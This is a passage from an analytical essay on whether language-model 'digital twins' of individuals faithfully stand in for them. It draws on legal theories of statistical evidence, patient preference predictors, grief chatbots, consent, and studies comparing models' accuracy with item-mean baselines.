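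Another objection is that people often make up their reasons after the fact, so a model that does the same resembles them in this respect. Li, Wu and colleagues reply that human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about cause and effect, whereas a language model's do not. They may underestimate how serious the objection is for their own method. GenMinds builds its graph from the reasons people give when asked. If those reasons are partly invented, the graph will include the inventions, and a model could score well on motif alignment by matching a person's inaccurate account of their reasoning.

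The graph also leaves out experiences. Its points are concepts such as transparency and crime, so it represents how one belief leads to another but not how the person came to have either. A model could do well on every RECAP measure without any memories of the person's life. The proposal therefore supports a requirement about the second half of the route, from beliefs to answers, but offers little support for one about the first half, from Venice to the beliefs.

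### Evidence about one person

The remaining argument comes from the law of evidence. Courts are often reluctant to decide a case on what lawyers call naked statistical evidence, which is a statistic about a group with nothing specific to the defendant. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) describes a Mrs Smith who swerved to avoid a taxi late at night and broke both legs. She could not see the taxi's colour. The town has two cab companies, and Red Cab operated six in ten of the cabs on the road that night, so the probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is 0.6. A civil claim need only be more probable than not, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

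The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In Thomson's criminal case, two men who both want a third man dead independently fire at him at the same moment. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. There is a 95 percent chance that the pellet was Tice's, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

Thomson thinks both cases lack evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness to whom the cab looked red would provide such evidence, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. She calls this backward-looking evidence. Forward-looking evidence points to a cause of the disputed fact, such as a party for Red Cab's drivers that turned into a drunken brawl just before the accident. Evidence can also share a cause with the disputed fact. If a red cab with a drunk driver hit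 a parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. The share of red cabs in the town has no such connection to this accident. A jury that relied on it might reach a true verdict, but Thomson says this would be "just luck".

The fact that many people similar to Parfit enjoy photography is the same kind of evidence as the six cabs in ten. A diary entry about a happy morning with his camera would be backward-looking evidence, since his enjoyment would explain why he wrote it. His trips to Venice are forward-looking evidence if they made him love photography, and backward-looking if he went because he already loved it. If his inability to form mental images led to both the trips and his love of photography, they share a cause. The trips pass Thomson's test in all three cases. A model can therefore have the right kind of evidence about Parfit even though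 nobody can establish what made him a photographer.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the same discomfort without requiring a causal connection. They compare two cases in which a bus has injured someone. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The probabilities are equal, yet courts will usually accept the witness and not the market share. Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to sensitivity. A sensitive belief is one that the person would most probably not hold if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the verdict would have been different. A verdict based on market share would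 have been the same whichever company owned the bus.

To apply this test to the model of Parfit, ask what it would have answered if he had disliked photography. A model that relies on his demographic group would still have answered yes. A model that relies on his diaries would probably have answered no, because a Parfit who disliked photography would have written different diaries. The argument against the behavioural criterion is then:

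1. An answer that rests only on group membership would be the same whether or not the person fits the group.
2. If an answer would be the same either way, nobody should treat it as that particular person's answer.
3. So a stand-in's answers must rest on evidence that would have been different if the person had been different.

How sensitive a model's answer is to what the person was like depends on two links, one from the person to the record and one from the record to the model. Suppose that if Parfit had disliked photography, his record would have had a 90 percent chance of showing it, and that a model with such a record would answer no 80 percent of the time when asked whether it likes photography. If the model always answers yes when the record shows no dislike, the chance that it would have answered no had Parfit disliked photography is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Deleting entries from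 the record tests only the second link, and not always well. If 50 entries show that Parfit loved photography, deleting those about Venice may not change the answer, even though the answer is highly sensitive to what he was like.

This argument supports the information version, with the condition that the information be tied to the person in the right way. It does not support the experience version. If Parfit once told a friend that he liked taking photographs, the friend's report would meet both Thomson's requirement and the sensitivity test without describing any experience that shaped Parfit.

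Some legal scholars reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, even an eyewitness places the defendant in a class, such as people with a certain kind of face. It is also often unclear which class to use. Parfit belonged to the classes of Oxford philosophers, people without mental images, and people who take a camera to Venice every year, and each would give a different probability that he enjoyed photography. Thomson can accept this, because she asks whether evidence is causally connected to the fact, not whether it is statistical. She counts statistics about a company's workforce as individualized evidence when they point to an intention to discriminate that would also explain why the company turned down a particular applicant. Taking a camera to Venice every year is causally connected to enjoying photography,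 while being an Oxford philosopher presumably is not.

The stronger reply comes from Enoch and colleagues themselves. They ask which of two criminal justice systems you would want your children to live under. One convicts only when the court has knowledge, or sensitive evidence, of guilt. The other uses less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. A later paper from the same group, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, again holds that their account of the intuition does not vindicate it. A behaviourist can make the same argument about personal models. If a model based on group statistics is right about a patient 90 percent of the time and one based on the patient's diaries is right only 80 percent of the time, insisting on the diaries means accepting twice as many mistakes.

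Enoch and colleagues justify the courts' caution by its effect on incentives. Suppose that 98 percent of the people in a stadium got in without paying, and that courts convict on that figure alone. Someone deciding whether to buy a ticket then has no legal reason to do so, since the court will convict him either way. Most of this justification doesn't carry over to stand-ins, because nobody needs to deter Parfit from disliking photography. A small part of it might, because a person who knows that their stand-in will answer from group averages has no reason to keep an honest record or write down a change of mind. Neither would change the model's answers.

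Sensitivity also seems irrelevant where people hardly differ. A model will be right to say that Parfit would rather not be in pain, and it doesn't matter that it would have said so even if he had been indifferent to pain. The legal scholar Michael Pardo has argued that courts should instead care whether a belief is safe, which roughly means that it could not easily have been false. The answer about pain is safe but not sensitive. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against Pardo and doubt that safety has the value he gives it.

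The choice between the two justice systems also depends on knowing which is more accurate. A tester who has measured two personal models on the right kind of question should probably prefer the more accurate one, wherever its answers come from. When nobody can measure accuracy, as with a choice the person never faced, the diary-based model has an advantage that does not depend on fetishism about knowledge. Its answer would probably have been different if the person had been different, which is some reason to expect it to be right about someone unusual.

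## The case that the right criterion depends on the use

A third view in the debate holds that what makes a stand-in good enough depends on what people will do with its answers, so neither criterion applies everywhere. A pollster and a doctor can both ask personal models about refusing a ventilator, but the pollster wants to know how many people would refuse, while the doctor wants to know whether one patient would. This view would explain why both sides have convincing examples, since they tend to take them from different uses.

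### Estimating a population's opinions

A pollster needs accurate totals, which the models can give without matching the individuals they stand in for. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people would answer yes to a question and 400 would answer no. If the models answer yes for all 400 people who would say no, and for only 200 of those who would say yes, the poll still reports the correct 60 percent, although 800 of the 1,000 models gave the wrong answer. This use requires less than the behavioural criterion, and it is hard to see why the pollster should care how the models produced their answers.

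But researchers often want more than a total. They may want to know which people hold a view, which views go together, or what would happen if circumstances changed. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) examines several of these questions separately in four studies that compare language models' answers with people's.

The first study, which did not model individuals, used free-association tests, in which people or models respond to a cue word with the first words they associate with it. Zhang and Ma linked each cue to its replies to form a network. The models' networks had clusters that partly resembled the human ones, but fewer than half of the words appeared in both.

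The second study used the participants from *Twin-2K-500*. Across 17 tasks, six base models predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. But on single questions, the correlation between people's answers and their models' answers was mostly below 0.30, so the models were poor at predicting who would give higher answers than others. The models also made too few human mistakes. The participants' answers showed 16 experimental effects, many of them well-known biases, and the models reproduced between five and eleven of these. Around 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine in one scenario, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2 to 9.4 percent for five of the models.

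The same study also used surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic. Accuracy was mostly between 75 and 80 percent, and giving the models the date or news of current events barely changed it. A researcher who wanted to know how opinion shifted during the pandemic could not rely on these models, even if their totals for a single month were good.

In the third study, the models filled in personality questionnaires. They did nearly as well with only the personality-related parts of a person's record as with the whole record, and worse with demographic facts alone. But the questions did not measure the same thing in models as in people. On one of the two questionnaires, more than half of the questions contributed to a trait such as openness to a significantly different degree, so a model and its source person could get the same openness score for different reasons. The fourth study compared free writing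 in English and Chinese. Richer records brought the content of the models' English texts closer to what people wrote, but people still mentioned more names, places and dates.

Zhang and Ma conclude that validity depends on "the specific form of comparability a research question requires". They also explain that a "what if" question is harder than a poll because a model told that someone is 65 may assume that the person is retired or in poor health. A researcher who changes only the age in a record may therefore have changed several things at once. Anyone using models to learn how age affects opinions needs something close to causal resemblance, even though no individual's answer matters to them.

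### Predicting what a patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman. Six months after her heart stopped, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

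In many places, whoever decides for S must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the first. The main alternative is to decide in the patient's best interests, but as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out, the patient's preferences matter under that standard too.

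Relatives are often wrong about those preferences. Earp and colleagues report that they do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is right. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor", an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces back to 2007. Researchers would ask a large sample of people about hypothetical treatments and correlate their answers with facts such as age and education. In a simplified example from Sharadin's *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), 90 percent of unmarried 34-year-old men with a degree prefer one treatment. The predictor then gives 90 percent confidence that a patient of this description prefers it.

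Sharadin asks whether relying on a preference predictor repeats the mistake of deciding a lawsuit on group statistics alone. He imagines that you have refused extensive palliative care in writing, for exactly the circumstances you are now in. The hospital gives it to you anyway, because 99.94 percent of people like you want it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor to override a written refusal, but you do seem to have a complaint. It is surprisingly hard to say what the complaint is, because people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences. If the percentage is high enough, following the statistics is more likely to give you what you want than following your document.

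Sharadin is inclined to reject one diagnosis, that the hospital offends against your autonomy by treating your preference as if your age and education had caused it, when you formed it for your own reasons. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine because his host listens to National Public Radio and he has learned that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may feel insulted to hear the reason. But the guest need not believe that the radio station determined her tastes, and she has little left to resent once he explains that he only wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin officially concludes only that anyone troubled by bare statistics in court should be troubled by them in hospital as well.

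The palliative care example is persuasive largely because of the written refusal. A hospital that overrides such a document is ignoring the best evidence it has about that patient. S never wrote one, so doctors who consulted statistics about women like her would not be disregarding anything she had said.

Earp and colleagues designed their personalized predictor, the P4, partly to avoid this dispute. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts and earlier treatment decisions. Ideally, people would also answer questions about hypothetical treatments while they were well, or make a series of trade-offs in an app. Builders could repeat the medical material more often in training than, say, a shopping history, to give it more influence. The system would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision,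 and how certain she would be. It might predict that S would probably want feeding to continue even though most women of her age would not.

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that using individual data is not enough. They think respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the personal reasoning behind the patient's preferences, which comes from knowing the person's life and relationships. Earp and colleagues reply, as defenders of the behavioural criterion do, that nobody demands this of relatives. Doctors will accept a daughter's report that her father said he would refuse a ventilator, even if she doesn't know why. This counts against requiring a medical stand-in to reason as the patient would, but not against requiring information about the individual, because the daughter's report relies on what her father said.

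Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 cannot reliably meet even that requirement. If a patient's messages do express relevant values, the family would do better to read them directly, because fine-tuning discards the date of a remark, its recipient and any sign that it was a joke. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will use patterns from the base model instead, such as a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. The family would then get group statistics in the patient's own voice and have no practical way to know it. Marchegiani would instead build a system that searches the record and shows the family what the patient wrote for and against the treatment, with dates and sources.

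This argument gives too little attention to what may be a common case, in which the record contains plenty of relevant evidence but nothing that settles the question. Over ten years S might have written about her grandmother's stroke, her faith and her dread of depending on others. A search could show all these passages to her husband and parents, but they already disagree, and relatives are not very good at making predictions from what they know of a patient. A model might be better at it. Marchegiani's worry about hidden guesswork is harder to answer. Builders could show the passages next to the prediction, but that would not prove that the prediction was based on those passages.

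There is little evidence yet about how well such systems work. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues write that they have not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. They point to a "P4-like" system built by a team that included two of their critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that the team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6 percent. All three versions, including one that used only demographic data, predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. That result supports the older, group-based predictor at least as much as the P4. None of the three versions was a language model trained on one person's writings.

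In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, now a very old model, predicted about 70 percent of choices between treatments. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample questions to 64 percent with ten and then levelled off. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* cautions that earlier figures of around 70 percent concerned average choices, which leaves open whether the model could predict the choices of patients who differ from one another.

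A much better score would still not settle what S wanted, because she cannot confirm the answer. Earp and colleagues (2026) note that even a patient who recovers may no longer want what they wanted before the illness. The doctor therefore has a practical reason to prefer an answer that depends on evidence about S herself.

Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Someone might refuse a prediction based on their social media posts, however accurate it was. Other patients may care less about the process than one would expect. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. A general theory of resemblance therefore cannot settle which sources a medical model may use, because that is partly for each patient to decide.

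### Conversation for the bereaved

*Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes how Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot of her best friend, who had died in a traffic accident, by feeding their saved conversations into an AI system. Someone who does this knows that the friend is dead and may want only to hear a familiar turn of phrase. For that purpose the chatbot needs a recognisable style, but it doesn't have to meet the full behavioural criterion, which would also require its opinion of a new film to match the one the friend would have had.

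Mourners will also believe some of the model's answers. A mother might ask a model of her son whether he was angry with her when he died. If the answer is no because its base model tends to produce kind answers, she has learned nothing about him. Even an answer that matched his exactly could mislead her, since he might have said no to spare her feelings. The answer has to come from evidence about what he felt, and if the record has none, the model's reply should be that the record doesn't show whether he was angry.

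Invented details could also affect what mourners remember. Karpus and Strasser describe a project in which Laokoon, a collective of Berlin artists, reconstructed a woman's life from five years of her Google searches and filmed an actress re-enacting it. The woman found much of it strikingly accurate. But when she met the actress, she broke off the conversation because she could no longer separate her own memories from the re-enacted ones. This is a single anecdote, but a widower may be more vulnerable to this confusion if a model of his wife describes a holiday they never took, since she is no longer there to correct it.

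Some companies promise more than conversation. Eternos, quoted by Annoni and colleagues, claims that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity". A customer who believes this wants the dead person to go on existing, and a model could meet both the behavioural and causal criteria without making that happen.

### Acting on someone's behalf

On this view, the authority to act for someone comes from consent, and resemblance cannot replace it. A woman who can predict all of her husband's decisions still needs his permission to sell his car, while a lawyer who barely knows him can sell it if he has signed a power of attorney. If Jeremy Allaire's AI double told an employee to go ahead with a purchase, whether Allaire had authorized the system to approve purchases would matter more than whether he would have agreed.

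Resemblance still bears on whether giving that power was wise. It can also affect what the person consented to. Someone who agrees to a model on the understanding that it will answer from her interviews has not agreed to one that answers from what most people her age think. Consent can also set limits unrelated to accuracy. Karpus and Strasser report that Daniel Dennett agreed to the model of himself on condition that it would not be accessible to third parties or outlive him.

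A person's consent does not always give a stand-in the authority to make the final decision. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a country in which doctors deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests and do not have to follow the instructions of a proxy whom the patient legally appointed.

A court case in Arizona shows that consent and resemblance don't always go together. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Chris Pelkey, an army veteran, in a road-rage incident in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed Horcasitas in the first person. The likeness spoke of forgiveness and said the two could have been friends in another life. Software supplied the face and voice, but Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She was therefore the real stand-in, since no model had predicted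 what Pelkey would say.

Wales's script may have been an excellent prediction. She has said that she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself and wrote what she believed her brother would have said. The script also does well by the causal criterion, because it drew on what she knew of him from a lifetime as his sister. But Pelkey had never agreed to let anyone speak as him in court. Arizona law allows a victim's family to address the judge, so Wales was entitled to say that her brother was a forgiving man. It is much less clear that she could forgive Horcasitas in Pelkey's name. Forgiving someone is an act, like making a promise, and even a correct prediction that Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas does not mean that he did. The judge nevertheless said that he felt the forgiveness was genuine.

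A strict demand for consent would rule out models of nearly everyone who died before such systems existed. Igor Kiriluk's friends, for example, had only his mother's permission to model him. A defender of the consent view can reply that people claim authority when they use a model to ask a court for mercy or sign a contract, but not when they want to reminisce with a model of a friend.

### When the use changes

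The most serious difficulty for this approach is that people also use a system for purposes its builders did not test. A mother who talks to a model of her son in the evenings may one day ask it what he would have wanted done with his savings. She types the question into the same box and gets the answer in the same voice, so she has no sign that a plausible answer, which was enough for their evening conversations, is not enough for this question.

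Annoni and colleagues describe a "metaphorical drift" in the name "digital twin". The term gained its credibility in engineering, where people can measure how closely a model follows a machine, and companies now apply it to chatbots that nobody has measured in that way. People can also cite evidence about one kind of model or use to support another. To argue that a P4 is feasible, Earp and colleagues cite a study in which models built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and values well. They accept that medical use would need further research, but Marchegiani objects that the models in the study were given the interviews in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about a fine-tuned model.

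The intended use of the P4 may be changing. A project page from NUS Medicine now describes it as a "patient co-pilot" that helps people connect their priorities to treatment decisions. A patient who is awake can correct the model, so this use requires much less of it than deciding for S does. But if that patient later loses consciousness, a detailed model of what mattered to her will already exist, and its name will describe it as a predictor of her preferences.

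Testing a system again for each new use works only if someone notices that the use has changed, and a family in an intensive care unit at night may not. Builders could instead hold every system to the standard of the most demanding use it is likely to reach. A pollster would then have to collect diaries and private messages for a survey that needed only totals, and once those records existed, people would find further uses for them. Restricting what a system can be used for may be safer than raising the standard for all of them. Dennett's conditions restricted how his model could be used, and the researchers deleted it after he died in 2024.

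## What accuracy scores show about the use of personal information

Builders usually defend a personal model with an accuracy score, which measures how close its answers come to the source person's. A good score largely satisfies the behavioural criterion. The causal criterion also requires that the person's own information produced the score, and a high score is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

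Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they enjoy visiting old cities, and the average answer is 70. One woman answers 82. Her personal model answers 72, which is 10 points off, so it scores 90. The item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer for everyone, scores 88 without using any information about her. Her answer is 12 points above the average, and the model's is only 2 points above it.

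The baseline does well whenever people's answers lie close together, so a score depends on the question as well as on the model. Correlations can also mislead. If the average answers to three questions are 20, 50 and 80, and someone answers 25, 45 and 85, a model that simply predicts the averages has a correlation of 0.98 with that person's answers, without using any personal information. To test whether a model can tell people apart, a tester has to calculate the correlation for each question separately, across everyone who answered it.

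### New questions for the same people

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered the 500 questions collected by Toubia and colleagues. The 1,784 participants answered questions on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. For each participant, the researchers put all of that person's earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and asked the model the same new questions.

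The researchers defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the model's, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome. To see how much the record contributed, they repeated the test with less information.

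| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because a guess can't be further off than the ends of the scale allow. The score with the full record is 0.119 higher, but the base model achieves 88 percent of that improvement with no personal information. The difference between the scores with the full record and with the demographic facts is so small that it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37).

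The correlations show more benefit from the record, although 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues preregistered the correlation measure and added the accuracy comparisons later. They show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, using an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model with their full records might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the one with the full records gets the difference between the two people right. On the actual question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. A small change in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the record had no effect.

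Even with the full record, the models' answers were closer on average to those the base model gave with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they stood in for (0.252). On questions with objectively correct answers, the models tended to answer correctly when the participants did not.

The base model's training data may also have included accounts of some of the experiments. In an unpublished experiment, participants tended to accept whichever option was the default, and the models did not. In a famous experiment on the same bias, the models showed it strongly. Peng and colleagues think published accounts of the famous experiment probably influenced the models. If so, a good score on a well-known question may be due more to those accounts than to the personal record.

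### Comparing models with the average answer

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how the item-mean baseline would have performed. Ahn, Mao and Lee made that comparison on four public datasets, using the original researchers' released predictions where available. To calculate the baseline for each participant, they averaged only the other participants' answers to the same question.

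| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Questionnaires by Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

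Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, but its exact definition varies between datasets, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The baseline scored highest on all four datasets. It had an advantage because it used other people's real answers to each question, which the models mostly had to estimate.

A model can be less accurate than a baseline that predicts the average answer for everyone and still use personal information very well. Suppose two people answer 82 and 58, and their models answer 96 and 72. The baseline predicts 70 for both, so it is off by 12 points each time. Each model is 14 points too high, but together they reproduce the full 24-point difference between the two people.

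The last column of the table deals with this problem. For each question, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer, *z̄*, from the person's answer, *z*, and from the model's, *ẑ*. This gives the deviations *d* = *z* − *z̄* and *d̂* = *ẑ* − *z̄*, which in the opening example are 12 for the woman and 2 for her model. They then squared the correlation between *d* and *d̂* across all people and questions.

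The measure is lenient, since a model that always captured exactly one-sixth of a person's deviation would score 100 percent, but it is slightly unfair to a model that answers some questions too high for everyone. Subtracting the model's own average from its answers instead raised the result for the new studies only from 4.44 to 5.70 percent. Badly placed averages therefore explain little of the failure, and the models were missing most of what distinguished one person from another.

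### How much of a person can be predicted

Some of what a model misses may be impossible to predict, because people change their answers for no lasting reason. Researchers estimate this variation by asking the same people the same questions again. Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 questions in a fourth session and gave each participant the same version of every experiment as before, so that different wording could not explain a changed answer.

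Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions to divide people's deviations from the average into a part that persisted, which they call stable signal, and a part that changed, or noise. Stable signal made up 61.2 percent of the variation and noise made up 38.8 percent. If no model can predict the noise, the highest possible score in the last column of the table is 61.2 percent for this dataset. The model's 5.28 percent is about 9 percent of that maximum.

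The stable signal has two parts. The person signal, a general tendency to answer most questions higher or lower than other people do, accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 were person-by-item signal, which is how someone differs from others on a particular question. If Parfit gave most cities low marks but Venice an unusually high one, the low marks would reflect his person signal and the mark for Venice his person-by-item signal. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58 percent of the latter.

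The model might have recovered so little because the records did not contain the relevant facts, or because it failed to use them. Ahn and colleagues say that their comparisons can't settle this, but some of their results suggest that both happened. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 percent of the variation between people. On 29 other questions it recovered only 0.4 percent, although people differed in stable ways about as much on both sets. The records may have contained more information about politics.

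The researchers also fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that learned from other participants how facts in the records predict answers to each question. It explained 15.35 percent of the variation, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model didn't turn into better predictions. The regression had an easier task, though, because it used other people's answers to the same question.

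Test-retest agreement can mislead builders who treat it as a perfect score. In the data from Toubia and colleagues, the model reached 89.0 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, but the item-mean baseline reached 92.6 percent. This is largely why Toubia and colleagues could report encouraging results for these models and Peng and colleagues disappointing ones.

A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If someone says yes to a question on eight days out of ten, at random, two of their answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always says yes will be right 80 percent of the time. A model that equals or beats the retest score may therefore only have learned the person's usual answer, which for many people is also the most common answer among people in general.

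### Giving the predictions to the wrong people

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the 4.44 percent reflected real information about individuals or was an accident of the data. Within each study, they scored the answers the model had produced for one participant against another participant's answers. They did this 10,000 times with different random pairings, and the share of variation explained never exceeded 0.036 percent.

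The match therefore depended on whose predictions they were. Reassignment doesn't change the average or spread of predictions for each question, so neither can account for the drop. It also doesn't change what the model received, but the personal record was the main difference between participants' prompts. With no personal information in the prompt, the model explained only 0.10 percent, so most of the match very likely came from the record.

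This is good evidence for what the information version of the causal criterion requires, but it shows little about what kind of information the model used. Demographic facts alone explained 2.19 percent, about half as much as the full record. A model that answered entirely from stereotypes about age, sex and party would also pass the test, because randomly chosen people usually differ in these respects. A stricter test would swap predictions only between people of the same age, sex, education and politics. If the match still fell sharply, stereotypes about those groups could not explain the drop.

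### A case where the record helped

The newest version of the study by Park and colleagues, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence that rich records can do more than this. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Random guessing was right 35 percent of the time, and always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Predictions based on demographic facts were only slightly more accurate, at 60.4 percent.

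Accuracy was 69.4 percent with interviews alone and 69.3 percent with survey answers alone. Using both raised it to 72.8 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for participants' own answers when retested two weeks later. The combined record closed about two-thirds of the gap in accuracy between predicting the most common answer and using participants' retest answers.

Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' comparisons. When a model had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those of a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75 percent of the time and the person's own answers 61 percent of the time. When the model had interviews and surveys, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64 percent of the time and the person's 73 percent of the time. They also matched the person's answers more often than they matched the demographic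 prediction, though only by 3.6 percentage points.

Interviews and surveys did not, however, help the model predict what participants did in five economic games played for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

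Correlation alone might have hidden part of this pattern. Predictions of personality traits from demographic facts had an average error of 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample's average for everyone, even though they correlated strongly (0.73) with people's real scores. Using interviews and surveys together reduced the error to 0.47, so the personal record did make personality predictions more accurate than the averages could.

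### Why the studies disagree

These groups' results on personal models are compatible, because the groups tested different models on different questions and scored them differently.

Scoring explains part of the difference. Suppose half of the people asked a question answer 60 and the other half 80. Predicting 70 for everyone is always ten points off, so it does well on a measure of distance but never matches an answer exactly. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the social survey, which gives a model more room to beat a generic prediction. Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though, because their richest models also moved away from the generic answer and towards the person's own.

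The base models may account for some of the rest. Most of the results from Peng and colleagues come from GPT-4.1, which is now old. But Ahn and colleagues examined predictions on the same questions from models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that they explained even less of the variation between people. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any of these models and might do better on those questions.

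The choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and institutions, which people talk about when they tell an interviewer their life story. Peng and colleagues asked about topics such as hiring algorithms and online targeting, to which a personality questionnaire is less relevant. In the economic games, the same model gained no accuracy from the same records about the same people, and a difference between models cannot explain that. The contrast that Ahn and colleagues found between policy questions and other questions also suggests that the choice of questions matters.

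Results on fine-tuning also appear to conflict. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' records and answers, and its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. But Ahn and colleagues found that, in two datasets, fine-tuned models recovered less of the person-by-item signal than the same models without fine-tuning.

But Park's model had trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on. Ahn's team used the collection of social science studies to test models on new questions. One fine-tuned model explained 7.57 percent of the variation between people in studies used for its training, and 0.73 percent in studies it had not seen. A smaller commercial model without this fine-tuning explained 1.77 percent of the variation in the unseen studies. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model how people's records relate to their answers to one question without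 improving its predictions for another. This matters because a stand-in is most useful on questions that nobody has asked yet.

Ahn and colleagues use the label "item-mean surrogate" for models that predict little beyond the average. The label fits the models they tested. It also fits the best model in the study by Park and colleagues quite well on the economic games, but not on the social survey.

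### Unusual people

A good average can also hide failures on unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. The study converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 for five traits and compared these with the people's real scores. All four models are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current performance.

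GPT-4's average error on openness to new experience was 0.50, apparently better than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. Its error was about 1.1 among the least open quarter of people and 0.2 among the most open quarter. It seems to have rated most people as fairly open, which was accurate for most of this sample. The random draw is also an easy baseline to beat, since guessing the average for everyone gives an error about 30 percent smaller if scores follow a bell curve.

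Taking the posts away often made little difference. One of the small models had an error of 0.49 on openness with the posts and 0.47 without them. Another model's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 without posts to 0.68 with them. This improvement may not reflect the use of personal information, because an error of 1.33 is so large that the model must have had a strange default, and anyone's posts might have been enough to correct it. Giving the model a different person's posts would show whether it needed the right person's.

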